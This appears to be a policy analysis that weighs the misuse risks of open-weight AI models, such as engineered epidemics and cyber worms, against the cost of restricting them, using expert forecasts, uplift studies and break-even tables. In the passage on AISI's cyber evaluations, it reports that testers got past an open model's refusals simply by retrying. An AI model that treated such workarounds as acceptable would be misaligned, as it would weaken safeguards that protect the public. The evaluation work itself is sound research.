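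A tenfold error in one link usually becomes a tenfold error in the result. If 200 people would try instead of 20, the extra expected deaths rise from 100 to 1,000, worth $14.2 billion a year. If only two would try, the extra deaths fall to 10, worth $142 million. A restriction that prevented all of this harm and cost $1 billion a year would pass a cost-benefit test with 20 or 200 attackers but fail with two.

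Errors in the success rates affect the estimate differently, because the analyst subtracts one rate from the other. If the chance of success with the model is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent, the extra deaths rise more than fourteenfold, to 1,450. If the chance of success with the best alternative is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, attackers would do better without the model, and releasing it would add no deaths.

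An estimate made by multiplying several uncertain links is more uncertain than any one of them. If each of four links could be three times too high or too low, and all four were wrong in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a factor of about nine is more realistic. Analysts usually work out such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each link from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

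### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the easiest link to test. In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both a task that stands in for part of an attack. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use an AI model. The difference between their success rates is the uplift. To measure the marginal risk of an open release, the researchers should also let the comparison group use closed models and older open-weight ones.

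Such studies can detect large effects but not small ones. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 1 percent to 11 percent, and about 8,000 to detect the rise from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent in the example above. A study of ordinary size could therefore find no significant uplift from a model that causes more than a billion dollars of expected harm a year.

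Testing the model alone is cheaper. Researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions, and ask experts what the score implies about attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists how each link would change if a model could solve progressively harder tasks. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates for a single type of attack, discuss them with the others, and revise them.

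### Estimates for biological attacks

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. Righetti considered one narrow threat, an individual or very small group who makes a virus and causes an epidemic. He estimated how many people have various levels of scientific training, how many of them could do the laboratory work and carry out the rest of the attack, how many would want to, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

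Righetti then asked what would change if a future AI system passed two tests. In one, the share of science and engineering graduates who could complete the laboratory work would rise by 10 percentage points with the system's help. In the other, the system would help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory. The table shows the central estimates, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

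| Result | Without the AI system | With it, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

In Righetti's estimate, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because trained biologists are assumed to be more likely to attempt an attack than the newly capable people. Righetti also assumes that everyone except the trained biologists becomes twice as willing to try once AI makes success more likely. With the central inputs, nearly half the increase in risk comes from this change in willingness, which no test of an AI model can measure.

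Righetti valued the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per death. These deaths could occur anywhere in the world. If they were spread evenly by population, about 500 would be in the United States. An agency that counted only those deaths, at $14.2 million each, would get about $7 billion.

The estimates of expected deaths are medians of the simulated results. A cost-benefit analysis requires the average, which is higher because a few results are extremely bad. If the results form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, ranges this wide imply averages about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 58,000 with it.

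Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, and the deaths they expected rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their estimates are only partial confirmation, because they had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before they answered.

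A larger survey gave similar results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

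The survey also asked about closed weights. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a common virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. This fell to 0.4 percent if governments required the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and required companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. Both measures together produce this reduction, so an analyst should not credit all of it to closing the weights.

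The highest estimate comes from a forum post and, unlike Righetti's, is specifically about open weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt compared a world with open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons to one where such models stay closed and well protected. Greenblatt estimated that the open-weight models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation, and valued the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion.

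Greenblatt's stated inputs give a figure below 100,000 deaths a year. He puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and says that open-weight models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Multiplying these gives a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. The total would reach 100,000 only if the chance rose by about 0.33 percentage points or some of the pandemics were much worse than COVID-19. A reader of the post calculated that pandemics since 1900 imply about 2.4 million expected deaths a year at today's population, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4 percent.

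Even so, Greenblatt thought the benefits of releasing these models probably outweighed the deaths, because outside researchers could use them to help prevent an even larger disaster, in which people lose control of much more powerful AI. Greenblatt was too unsure of this to campaign for release. An analyst can therefore expect many misuse deaths and still judge release beneficial, if they believe openness also prevents deaths.

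### Estimates for cyberattacks

A simpler way to estimate cyber harm is to multiply current losses by the percentage that AI adds. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates of current losses and builds its own from UK and US victim surveys and data on security spending. It puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate is around a tenth of the European Commission's €5.5 trillion, though it excludes indirect costs such as lost business and stolen designs.

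From a baseline of $500 billion a year, a 20 percent increase would add $100 billion a year, and a 0.2 percent increase would add $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to detect such changes directly. A government could therefore allow a release that costs the world billions of dollars and never see the effect in its crime statistics.

Murray and colleagues modeled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In seven of them, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. The expected damage appeared to fall for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may be partly an artifact of the method. For most of the attack types, the researchers used estimates from a language model playing the part of various experts, and its ranges were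 narrower than those in the baseline data, which lowered the averages.

Murray and colleagues had both human and simulated estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The humans expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulations did, in places more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their baseline also includes little or no AI, so even accurate figures would overstate the harm a government could prevent by restricting open weights alone.

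In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) came closer to the question of open release. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They estimate that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to imagine a model that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the attack code such worms need. The question was what would happen if its developer released it with open weights and no safeguards.

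The median expert's estimate of the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41 percent, and the median superforecaster's estimate tripled, to 15 percent. These increases of about 29 and 10 percentage points add at least $2.9 billion and $1 billion, respectively, to expected annual damage.

When Halstead and Righetti asked about total damage from worms, the answers were much higher. The experts' median rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion a year, and the superforecasters' from $10 billion to $33 billion. The two researchers consider the starting figures implausible, because past worms imply only about $1 billion a year. An analyst should therefore put more weight on the estimates for a single large worm.

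They also asked about alternatives to immediate open release. One was to keep the model closed, with safeguards. The other was to give selected defenders unrestricted access for four months and then publish the weights. The median respondents thought both would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Some thought four months was too short to fix enough software, and others expected skilled attackers to steal the weights of a closed model.

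The table compares the estimates of yearly probability.

| Source | Event | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Halstead and Righetti, experts | Worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% |
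| Halstead and Righetti, superforecasters | Same | About 5% | 15% |

Every row compares more and less capable AI, not open and closed release, so the marginal risk of opening the weights could be smaller than the difference between the two columns.

Broader forecasts are even harder to apply to open weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That is about 4 percent a year if the risk is constant. But the estimate includes accidents and military systems, which respondents mentioned at least as often as deliberate misuse. The experts also predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly,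 up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA's plan for early warning depended on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for cyberattacks in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reports that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

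AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from work that a technically trained beginner could do to work for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025, almost seven months older.

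The safeguards of the open-weight models hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which performed less well. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs at the highest of these prices and 840 at the lowest. A cheaper open-weight model can therefore allow more attempts, even if it is less capable than a closed one.

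These results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to maximize their performance. The results also apply only to cyberattacks, and the gap may not stay the same. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match them as quickly.

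Other measurements suggest that the gap has narrowed since 2024. A study from that year by the research group Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a later estimate of 4 to 8 months, based on outside data. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, US government tests show that Chinese models have gained cyber ability since early 2025 but still consistently trail American ones.

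Restricting a single model prevents harm only until another open-weight model catches up. If the model in the worked example would cause 100 extra deaths a year, but a rival will publish an equally capable one in six months, blocking the first model prevents about 50 expected deaths in total. An analyst who counted 100 deaths a year for ten years would overstate the benefit twentyfold. A rule that covered both models could prevent more deaths.

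### Where the estimates are weakest

Past events are weak evidence of how likely the rarest attacks are. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic had been 0.15 percent for the past 50 years, the chance of seeing none would have been 93 percent, and at 1.05 percent a year it would still have been 59 percent. The historical record therefore cannot show which of Righetti's two figures is closer to the truth.

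Two major worms since 2009 imply about a 13 percent chance of one in any given year, but the estimate would be about 19 percent with one more worm and about 6 percent with one fewer. The largest attacks that analysts worry about also have no close precedent. A July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, finds that a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far.

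Some critics think numbers like these should not guide policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that no past event tells us much about the chance of AI causing human extinction, so estimates of it are not justified well enough to base policy on. The argument applies less to misuse, because there are past cases of fraud and computer worms to study, and researchers can test some of the steps in a biological attack. It is most convincing for quantities that nobody has observed, such as how many people would attempt an attack once it became easier.

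Attackers also respond to incentives. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that attacks could multiply once they become very profitable, while victims who lose too much money would improve their defenses. For example, if an attempted crime costs $1,000 and a success pays $50,000, a criminal with a 1 percent chance of success loses an average of $500 per attempt. At 3 percent, the criminal gains an average of $500, so a crime that hardly anyone attempts could become common.

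Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by estimating how AI changes the number of attackers and attempts, but the experts still have to guess how strongly criminals will respond. The risk models can also leave out benefits to defenders. The Decoder mentions that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack. An analyst should subtract any harm that such use prevents from the estimate.

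Secrecy makes some estimates impossible for outsiders to check. Righetti deliberately gave less detail about the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and relied heavily on private conversations with experts to estimate it. In cybersecurity, criminals rarely publicize their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. A government could ask reviewers with security clearance to examine the hidden evidence, but the public would have to trust their judgment.

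Expert estimates differ by more than most policy analyses could accommodate. Second Thoughts reports that two experts estimated how many Americans could misuse the genetic code of viruses. One put the number in the tens of thousands and the other put it under a hundred, a difference of at least a hundredfold for a single step on the path to harm. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap. The groups were also small. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, of whom nine took part, while Halstead and Righetti had 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

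Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemics thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' other answers were right, the risk was by then already closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent. But some of them might have considered the test a weaker sign of danger after seeing AI pass it so early.

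Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected that in 2029 or 2031 AI would reach the level described in the survey. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, the two wrote that they could not rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would already reach it.

Participants at a June 2025 meeting in Oxford recommended quantifying the AI risks that analysts can model and systematically describing the rest, according to a summary by the university's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025). Even a poor estimate can be useful if the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. If Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths is ten times too high, the AI system would still cause 1,200 expected deaths a year worldwide. If the figure is a hundred times too high, the system would cause 120, and whether a restriction is worthwhile would depend much more on its cost.

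## How much risk must a restriction remove to justify its cost?

Analysts who cannot estimate the chance of an attack can use a break-even analysis, which calculates how much a rule would have to reduce that chance to justify its cost. If restricting open-weight models cost $5 billion a year, the restriction would have to cut the yearly probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people by about 3.5 percentage points. For an attack that kills a million people, a cut of 0.035 percentage points would be enough. The $5 billion figure is illustrative, because the available estimates of the value of open models do not measure the cost of restricting them.

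### Turning the calculation around

The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study of controls on chemicals that people can make into bombs, compares cost-benefit analysis with two alternatives. Cost-effectiveness analysis puts a money value only on the costs and compares them with a measure of benefit, such as the number of deaths prevented. Analysts can use break-even analysis when they can't monetize or quantify the benefits. According to the study, the Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis in much of its recent work on major rules against terrorism.

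For a rule against attacks, the calculation is:

**required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from one attack**

In the earlier hypothetical, criminals might shut down a hospital network, which would cost $200 million. A restriction that costs $5 million a year must cut the yearly chance of a shutdown by 2.5 percentage points to break even ($5 million ÷ $200 million), which is equivalent to preventing one shutdown every 40 years on average. The restriction in that example cut the chance by only one point, so it would not justify its cost.

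The analyst still needs to know the cost of the rule and the loss from an attack. Since attacks vary greatly in size, agencies usually repeat the calculation for several scenarios.

### Poisoned food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used three scenarios for a rule, finalized in 2016, requiring food companies to guard against deliberate contamination. According to Food Safety News (2014), the agency was mainly concerned about a "sophisticated insider" with legitimate access to the food system. The table shows how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, reported the thresholds for the proposed rule, and GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported those for the final one.

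| Type of attack | Proposed rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to past deliberate contamination in the US | 18–37 a year | 28–48 a year |
| As many casualties as a major outbreak of food poisoning | One or two a year | One or two a year |
| Catastrophic, with thousands of deaths | One every 350–730 years | One every 270–460 years |

The thresholds for the proposed rule can be reproduced by dividing the loss from an attack by the rule's annual cost. The FDA expected the rule to cost domestic companies $180 million a year and all companies, including foreign ones, about $370 million. It valued the loss from a catastrophic attack at $130 billion. The rule would therefore justify its cost to all companies if it prevented one such attack every 351 years, and its cost to domestic companies alone if it prevented one every 722 years. The thresholds for the smallest attacks imply a loss of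 about $10 million per attack.

The final thresholds are more demanding. If the FDA still valued a catastrophic attack at $130 billion, these thresholds imply that the rule would cost about $280 million to $480 million a year.

Richard Bruns, an FDA economist, said at a public meeting that "in most years, the economic benefit of this rule will be zero." If so, the rule would not prevent dozens of small attacks a year, or even one large one. The case for it therefore depends on catastrophic attacks, and past experience can't show whether these would happen often enough to justify the rule's cost, as is also true of engineered epidemics.

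### Pipelines, borders and private aircraft

In *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed cybersecurity requirements for pipelines and railroads. In 2021, a ransomware attack had led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines on the East Coast. TSA estimated its proposal would cost $2.16 billion over ten years, or about $308 million a year.

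| Who pays | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Passenger railroads and transit systems | $881 million |
| Freight railroads | $686 million |
| Pipelines | $580 million |
| TSA | $14 million |
| Bus companies | $0.2 million |

TSA described its proposal's benefits in words, such as faster recovery after an attack, and included a break-even analysis. At $308 million a year, the proposal would cover its cost if it prevented a $1 billion attack about every three years or a $10 billion attack about every 32 years. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms are estimated to have cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

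Analysts can also express the threshold as a percentage of existing losses, as UK officials did when they calculated that the Online Safety Act had to prevent 1.3 percent of the harm they had valued in money. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* combines break-even analysis with a computer model of terrorism risk and applies the method to a rule on the documents people need to enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere.

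Suppose such a rule costs $300 million a year. If the model's estimate of expected losses from terrorism is $3 billion a year, the rule must reduce them by 10 percent to break even. If the estimate is $600 million, the rule must reduce them by half, which would be a large reduction for a document check. Officials can judge a percentage more easily than the chance of one particular attack, but the percentage depends on an estimate of total risk, and the main reason to use break-even analysis is to avoid making that estimate.

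Reviewers have generally accepted these methods as second best. When the Mercatus Center scored the analysis of a proposed security program for large private aircraft, it said that the benefits of preventing terrorism were probably impossible to measure and that break-even analysis was "about as good as it can do".

### Identifying cloud customers

The US government has also estimated the cost of a rule aimed partly at AI misuse. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that this definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which also led to NTIA's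 report on open weights.

The department estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. It counted 25 cloud providers for the lower estimate. For the upper one, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It then estimated the hours that managers and lawyers would spend on seven tasks, such as reading the rule, checking new customers and sending in annual certificates, and multiplied those hours by their wages.

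The department did not put a money value on the benefits. It said it lacked the data to do so precisely, but that the potential costs of attacks were "undoubtedly high". It also did not calculate a break-even threshold, though it had most of the information it needed. To break even at the upper cost estimate, the rule would have to prevent one $10 billion attack every 58 years, which means cutting the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.7 percentage points. At the lower estimate, it would have to prevent one every 37,000 years.

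These thresholds may be too low, because the seven tasks do not include lost sales. A foreign customer who dislikes identity checks can rent computers from a company outside the United States. American companies would lose business if honest customers did this, and the rule would prevent fewer attacks if criminals did. A restriction on open weights raises both problems on a larger scale.

### The cost of replacing open models

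To calculate a threshold for open-weight models, an analyst needs to know what people would lose if a government restricted the models. One way to estimate that loss is to calculate the cost of replacing what is now free. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, applies this method to open-source software and is the source of NTIA's reference to "trillions" in economic value.

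An estimate quoted by Willison (2025) puts the cost of recreating the most widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion. Its value to the companies that use it is about $8.8 trillion, because each company would otherwise have to replace the software for itself. Companies would then need to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the value to users, depending on the assumptions.

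The two main estimates differ by a factor of about 2,100 because one counts the work of writing the software once and the other counts it again for each company that uses it. The same choice arises with AI models. If 50 organizations that rely on an open-weight model each had to train a replacement for $100 million, about the cost of GPT-4, they would spend $5 billion in total, but they would spend only $100 million if one of them trained a replacement and shared it with the others.

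Most of these organizations would pay for a closed model or give up the project rather than train a replacement. The cost of training one is therefore the most they could lose, and is usually far more than they would lose. The $8.8 trillion is also the total cost of replacing existing software, not a yearly cost.

According to *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), about 3,000 programmers created more than 90 percent of the value of open source software. If the value of open-weight models is similarly concentrated, a rule that covered only a few of the most popular ones could still be expensive.

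### What users save with open models

Another method is to compare the prices of open and closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 20 percent of the service's text but earned 4 percent of its revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90 percent as well on a test of advanced science questions.

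Nagle and Yue then estimated that if open models did not exist, and their users switched to the cheapest closed models that performed at least as well, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by 1.0 to 3.5 percent. Across an estimated world market of $35.1 billion in 2025, that would be $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The amount is small because few customers used open models and some closed models were also cheap.

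Their best-known figure, $24.8 billion a year, is instead an estimate of what customers could have saved in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better on standard tests. Under other assumptions about the size of the market and the choice of replacement, the estimate ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Users were not making the $24.8 billion in savings, so a restriction would not cost them that amount in the year it took effect. Some may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as legal protection or the cost of adapting their software. But a permanent restriction could prevent users from making these savings later. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post by the technology investor Tunguz, reports a more recent snapshot in which open-weight models handled 69.1 percent of the text on OpenRouter. If the savings users already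 make grew in proportion to that share, they would now be about $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion a year, even without any growth in the market.

| Estimate | Amount | What it measures | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, creators | $4.15 billion, once | Cost of rewriting widely used open-source software | AI models; value to users |
| Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, users | $2.6–13.2 trillion, once | Cost if each company had to replace the software it uses | AI models; the effect of restricting only some releases |
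| Nagle and Yue, current savings | $350 million–$1.23 billion a year | Extra spending if users of open models had to use closed ones | Models run on users' own computers; fine-tuned models; research |
| Nagle and Yue, possible savings | $20.1–48.3 billion a year | Savings if users of closed models switched to better and cheaper open ones | Users' other reasons for choosing closed models |

### Higher prices and real losses

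If a restriction made users pay the higher prices of closed models, much of the extra money would be a transfer from users to developers rather than a cost to society. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price difference between open and closed models to competition. Any company can host an open model, so prices fall toward the cost of running it, while the developer of a closed model can charge more.

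Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year to run an open model and would have to pay $600,000 for a closed one that costs its developer the same $100,000 to run. If the company pays the higher price, it loses $500,000 and the developer gains $500,000, so society as a whole loses nothing. If the project is worth only $300,000 to the company, the company will drop it instead. Society then loses $200,000, the project's value minus the $100,000 cost of running the model.

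An analyst following US guidance would therefore count the abandoned projects in full but report most of the higher payments separately, unless the money went abroad. By this reasoning, the $350 million to $1.23 billion range overstates the cost to society. But it also leaves out a benefit to people who never use open models, since competition from open models probably keeps the prices of closed ones down.

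The OpenRouter data also exclude some uses that closed models can't easily replace, such as hospitals running models on their own computers to protect patient records, companies fine-tuning models for special purposes, and people using open image generators.

### Lost research

Nagle and Yue did not measure what researchers and other developers learn from open models. They think this benefit may be substantial, possibly larger than the savings they measured.

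An analyst could use research budgets to roughly estimate the research value lost to a restriction. Suppose scientists spend $2 billion a year on projects that need the latest open weights, a restriction makes this work 20 percent less productive, and each dollar of research is normally worth $3 to society. The loss would be $2 billion × 0.2 × 3, or $1.2 billion a year. If the government let vetted researchers keep using the weights and this prevented three-quarters of the loss, $300 million a year would remain. All these inputs are hypothetical, and the $3 return is especially uncertain because a few discoveries may account for most of it.

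The cost of a restriction would also change over time. In its first year, users would still have all the models developers had already released, but those models would fall further behind as closed models improved. If the cost started at $1 billion and rose by $1 billion a year, it would average $5 billion over nine years.

That makes $5 billion a year a reasonable figure for an example. It is more than users saved by using open models in 2025, which allows for lost research and private uses, but much less than the savings Nagle and Yue think are possible. A narrow rule that delayed a few releases could cost far less.

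### The threshold for open-weight models

The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, so an attack that kills 10,000 people causes a loss of $142 billion. To justify a cost of $5 billion a year, a restriction would have to reduce the annual probability of such an attack by about 3.5 percentage points, which amounts to preventing one every 28 years on average. If the attack would kill a million people, the loss would be $14.2 trillion, and the restriction would have to prevent one every 2,840 years.

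The table shows the required cut in yearly probability, in percentage points, for other costs and death tolls.

| Deaths in the attack | Restriction costs $1 billion a year | $5 billion a year | $25 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 35 | Impossible |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1 million | 0.0070 | 0.035 | 0.18 |

In the cell marked "Impossible", the restriction would have to prevent 1.76 attacks a year to justify its cost. Even if one attack a year were certain, stopping it would not be enough, so an analyst can reject the restriction without estimating the probability of an attack.

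The thresholds depend on how the analyst values deaths. For an attack that kills 10,000 people, valuing each death at $8 million raises the threshold from 3.5 points to 6.3, while $20 million lowers it to 2.5. The choice of whose deaths to count matters more. If a disease killed a million people around the world in proportion to population, only about 42,000 would be Americans. If an agency counted only those deaths, the restriction would have to cut the risk by about 0.84 points instead of 0.035. To be consistent, the agency would also have to leave out the costs to foreign users of open models, which would lower the threshold.

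A restriction may also prevent several kinds of harm. An analyst who can price some of them should first subtract the value of preventing them from the restriction's cost. If the restriction prevented $2 billion a year in fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, the deaths it prevented would have to justify only the remaining $3 billion, and the threshold for the 10,000-death attack would fall to 2.1 points.

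Different attacks can be combined in the same way. Suppose a restriction reduces the yearly chance of a 10,000-death attack by 1 point and of a million-death attack by 0.02 points, and prevents $1 billion in fraud:

**(0.01 × $142 billion) + (0.0002 × $14.2 trillion) + $1 billion = $5.26 billion**

The total is more than $5 billion, so the restriction is worthwhile, although neither reduction in the chance of an attack would justify it alone.

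### When attackers can use another model

These thresholds show how much risk a restriction has to remove, which may be much less than the risk that exists. Some attackers would never have used the restricted models, and others would switch to something similar. An analyst can allow for this with one more term, the effectiveness of the restriction, which is the share of the initial probability that it removes:

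**required initial probability = yearly cost ÷ (effectiveness × loss from one attack)**

Suppose the restricted models would be involved in half of all attempts, and 60 percent of the people making those attempts would switch to a model that works just as well. If the others gave up, the restriction would remove 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of the risk. At a cost of $5 billion a year, the restriction would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a 10,000-death attack without it was at least 17.6 percent.

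| Effectiveness | Required initial probability, 10,000 deaths | Required initial probability, 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5% | 0.035% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 0.070% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 0.18% |
| 5% | 70% | 0.70% |
| 2% | Impossible | 1.8% |

Substitution is a serious problem for a rule that applies in only one country. Nagle and Yue found that the most powerful open models of 2025 came mainly from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An American rule that did not cover those companies would leave attackers with good alternatives, while an agreement that covered them could be much more effective.

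But honest users can switch too, which reduces the restriction's cost. If a company replaces a restricted American model with an equally good Chinese one, it loses little. In the extreme case where switching removes 80 percent of both the cost and the benefit, the restriction costs $1 billion instead of $5 billion. It then breaks even if the initial probability of the 10,000-death attack is only 3.5 percent, the same as if nobody had switched.

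The 17.6 percent figure is therefore based on the assumption that attackers find substitutes and honest users do not. This could be partly true, because a bank or government agency may refuse to use a foreign model that a criminal would use. If switching by users reduced the cost only to $3 billion and effectiveness stayed at 20 percent, the required probability would be 10.6 percent. An analyst who ignores substitution among users will therefore set the threshold too high.

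The calculation should also count costs and benefits over the same period. If a restriction on one release prevents attacks only until a rival publishes an equally capable model, much of its cost also ends then, because users can switch to the new model.

### Can break-even analysis justify anything?

Critics can fairly object that a break-even analysis lets readers reach whatever conclusion they already favored. The FDA's final thresholds ranged from 48 small attacks a year to one catastrophic attack every 460 years. A supporter of the rule could point to the catastrophe and an opponent to the small attacks, and the calculation would not show who was right. Agencies can also make almost any rule look worthwhile by imagining a large enough attack.

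Officials have sometimes openly held security rules to a lower standard. The Center for Effective Government's *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy* reports that John Graham, the departing head of the White House's regulatory review office, said that "a more practical and 'soft' test" would apply to homeland security rules. The center, an advocacy group, complained that the same administration had used strict cost-benefit tests to block health, safety and environmental rules.

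Agencies create another problem when they analyze each rule separately. Suppose ten security rules each cost $370 million a year, and each would be worthwhile if it prevented one $130 billion attack every 350 years. Together they would have to prevent one every 35 years. If such attacks would happen only once a century without the rules, the ten together cannot be worth their cost, even though each might look reasonable alone. A restriction on open weights would have the same problem if other policies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, already prevented most of the attacks it was supposed to stop.

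Defenders of the method can reply that it shows which belief the decision depends on. Suppose three officials are considering the $5 billion restriction, and all think there is a 5 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people.

| Official | Effectiveness of the restriction | Yearly chance of a million-death attack | Value of the restriction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | None | $1.4 billion | Reject |
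| Ben | 80% | None | $5.7 billion | Approve |
| Carla | 20% | 0.5% | $15.6 billion | Approve |

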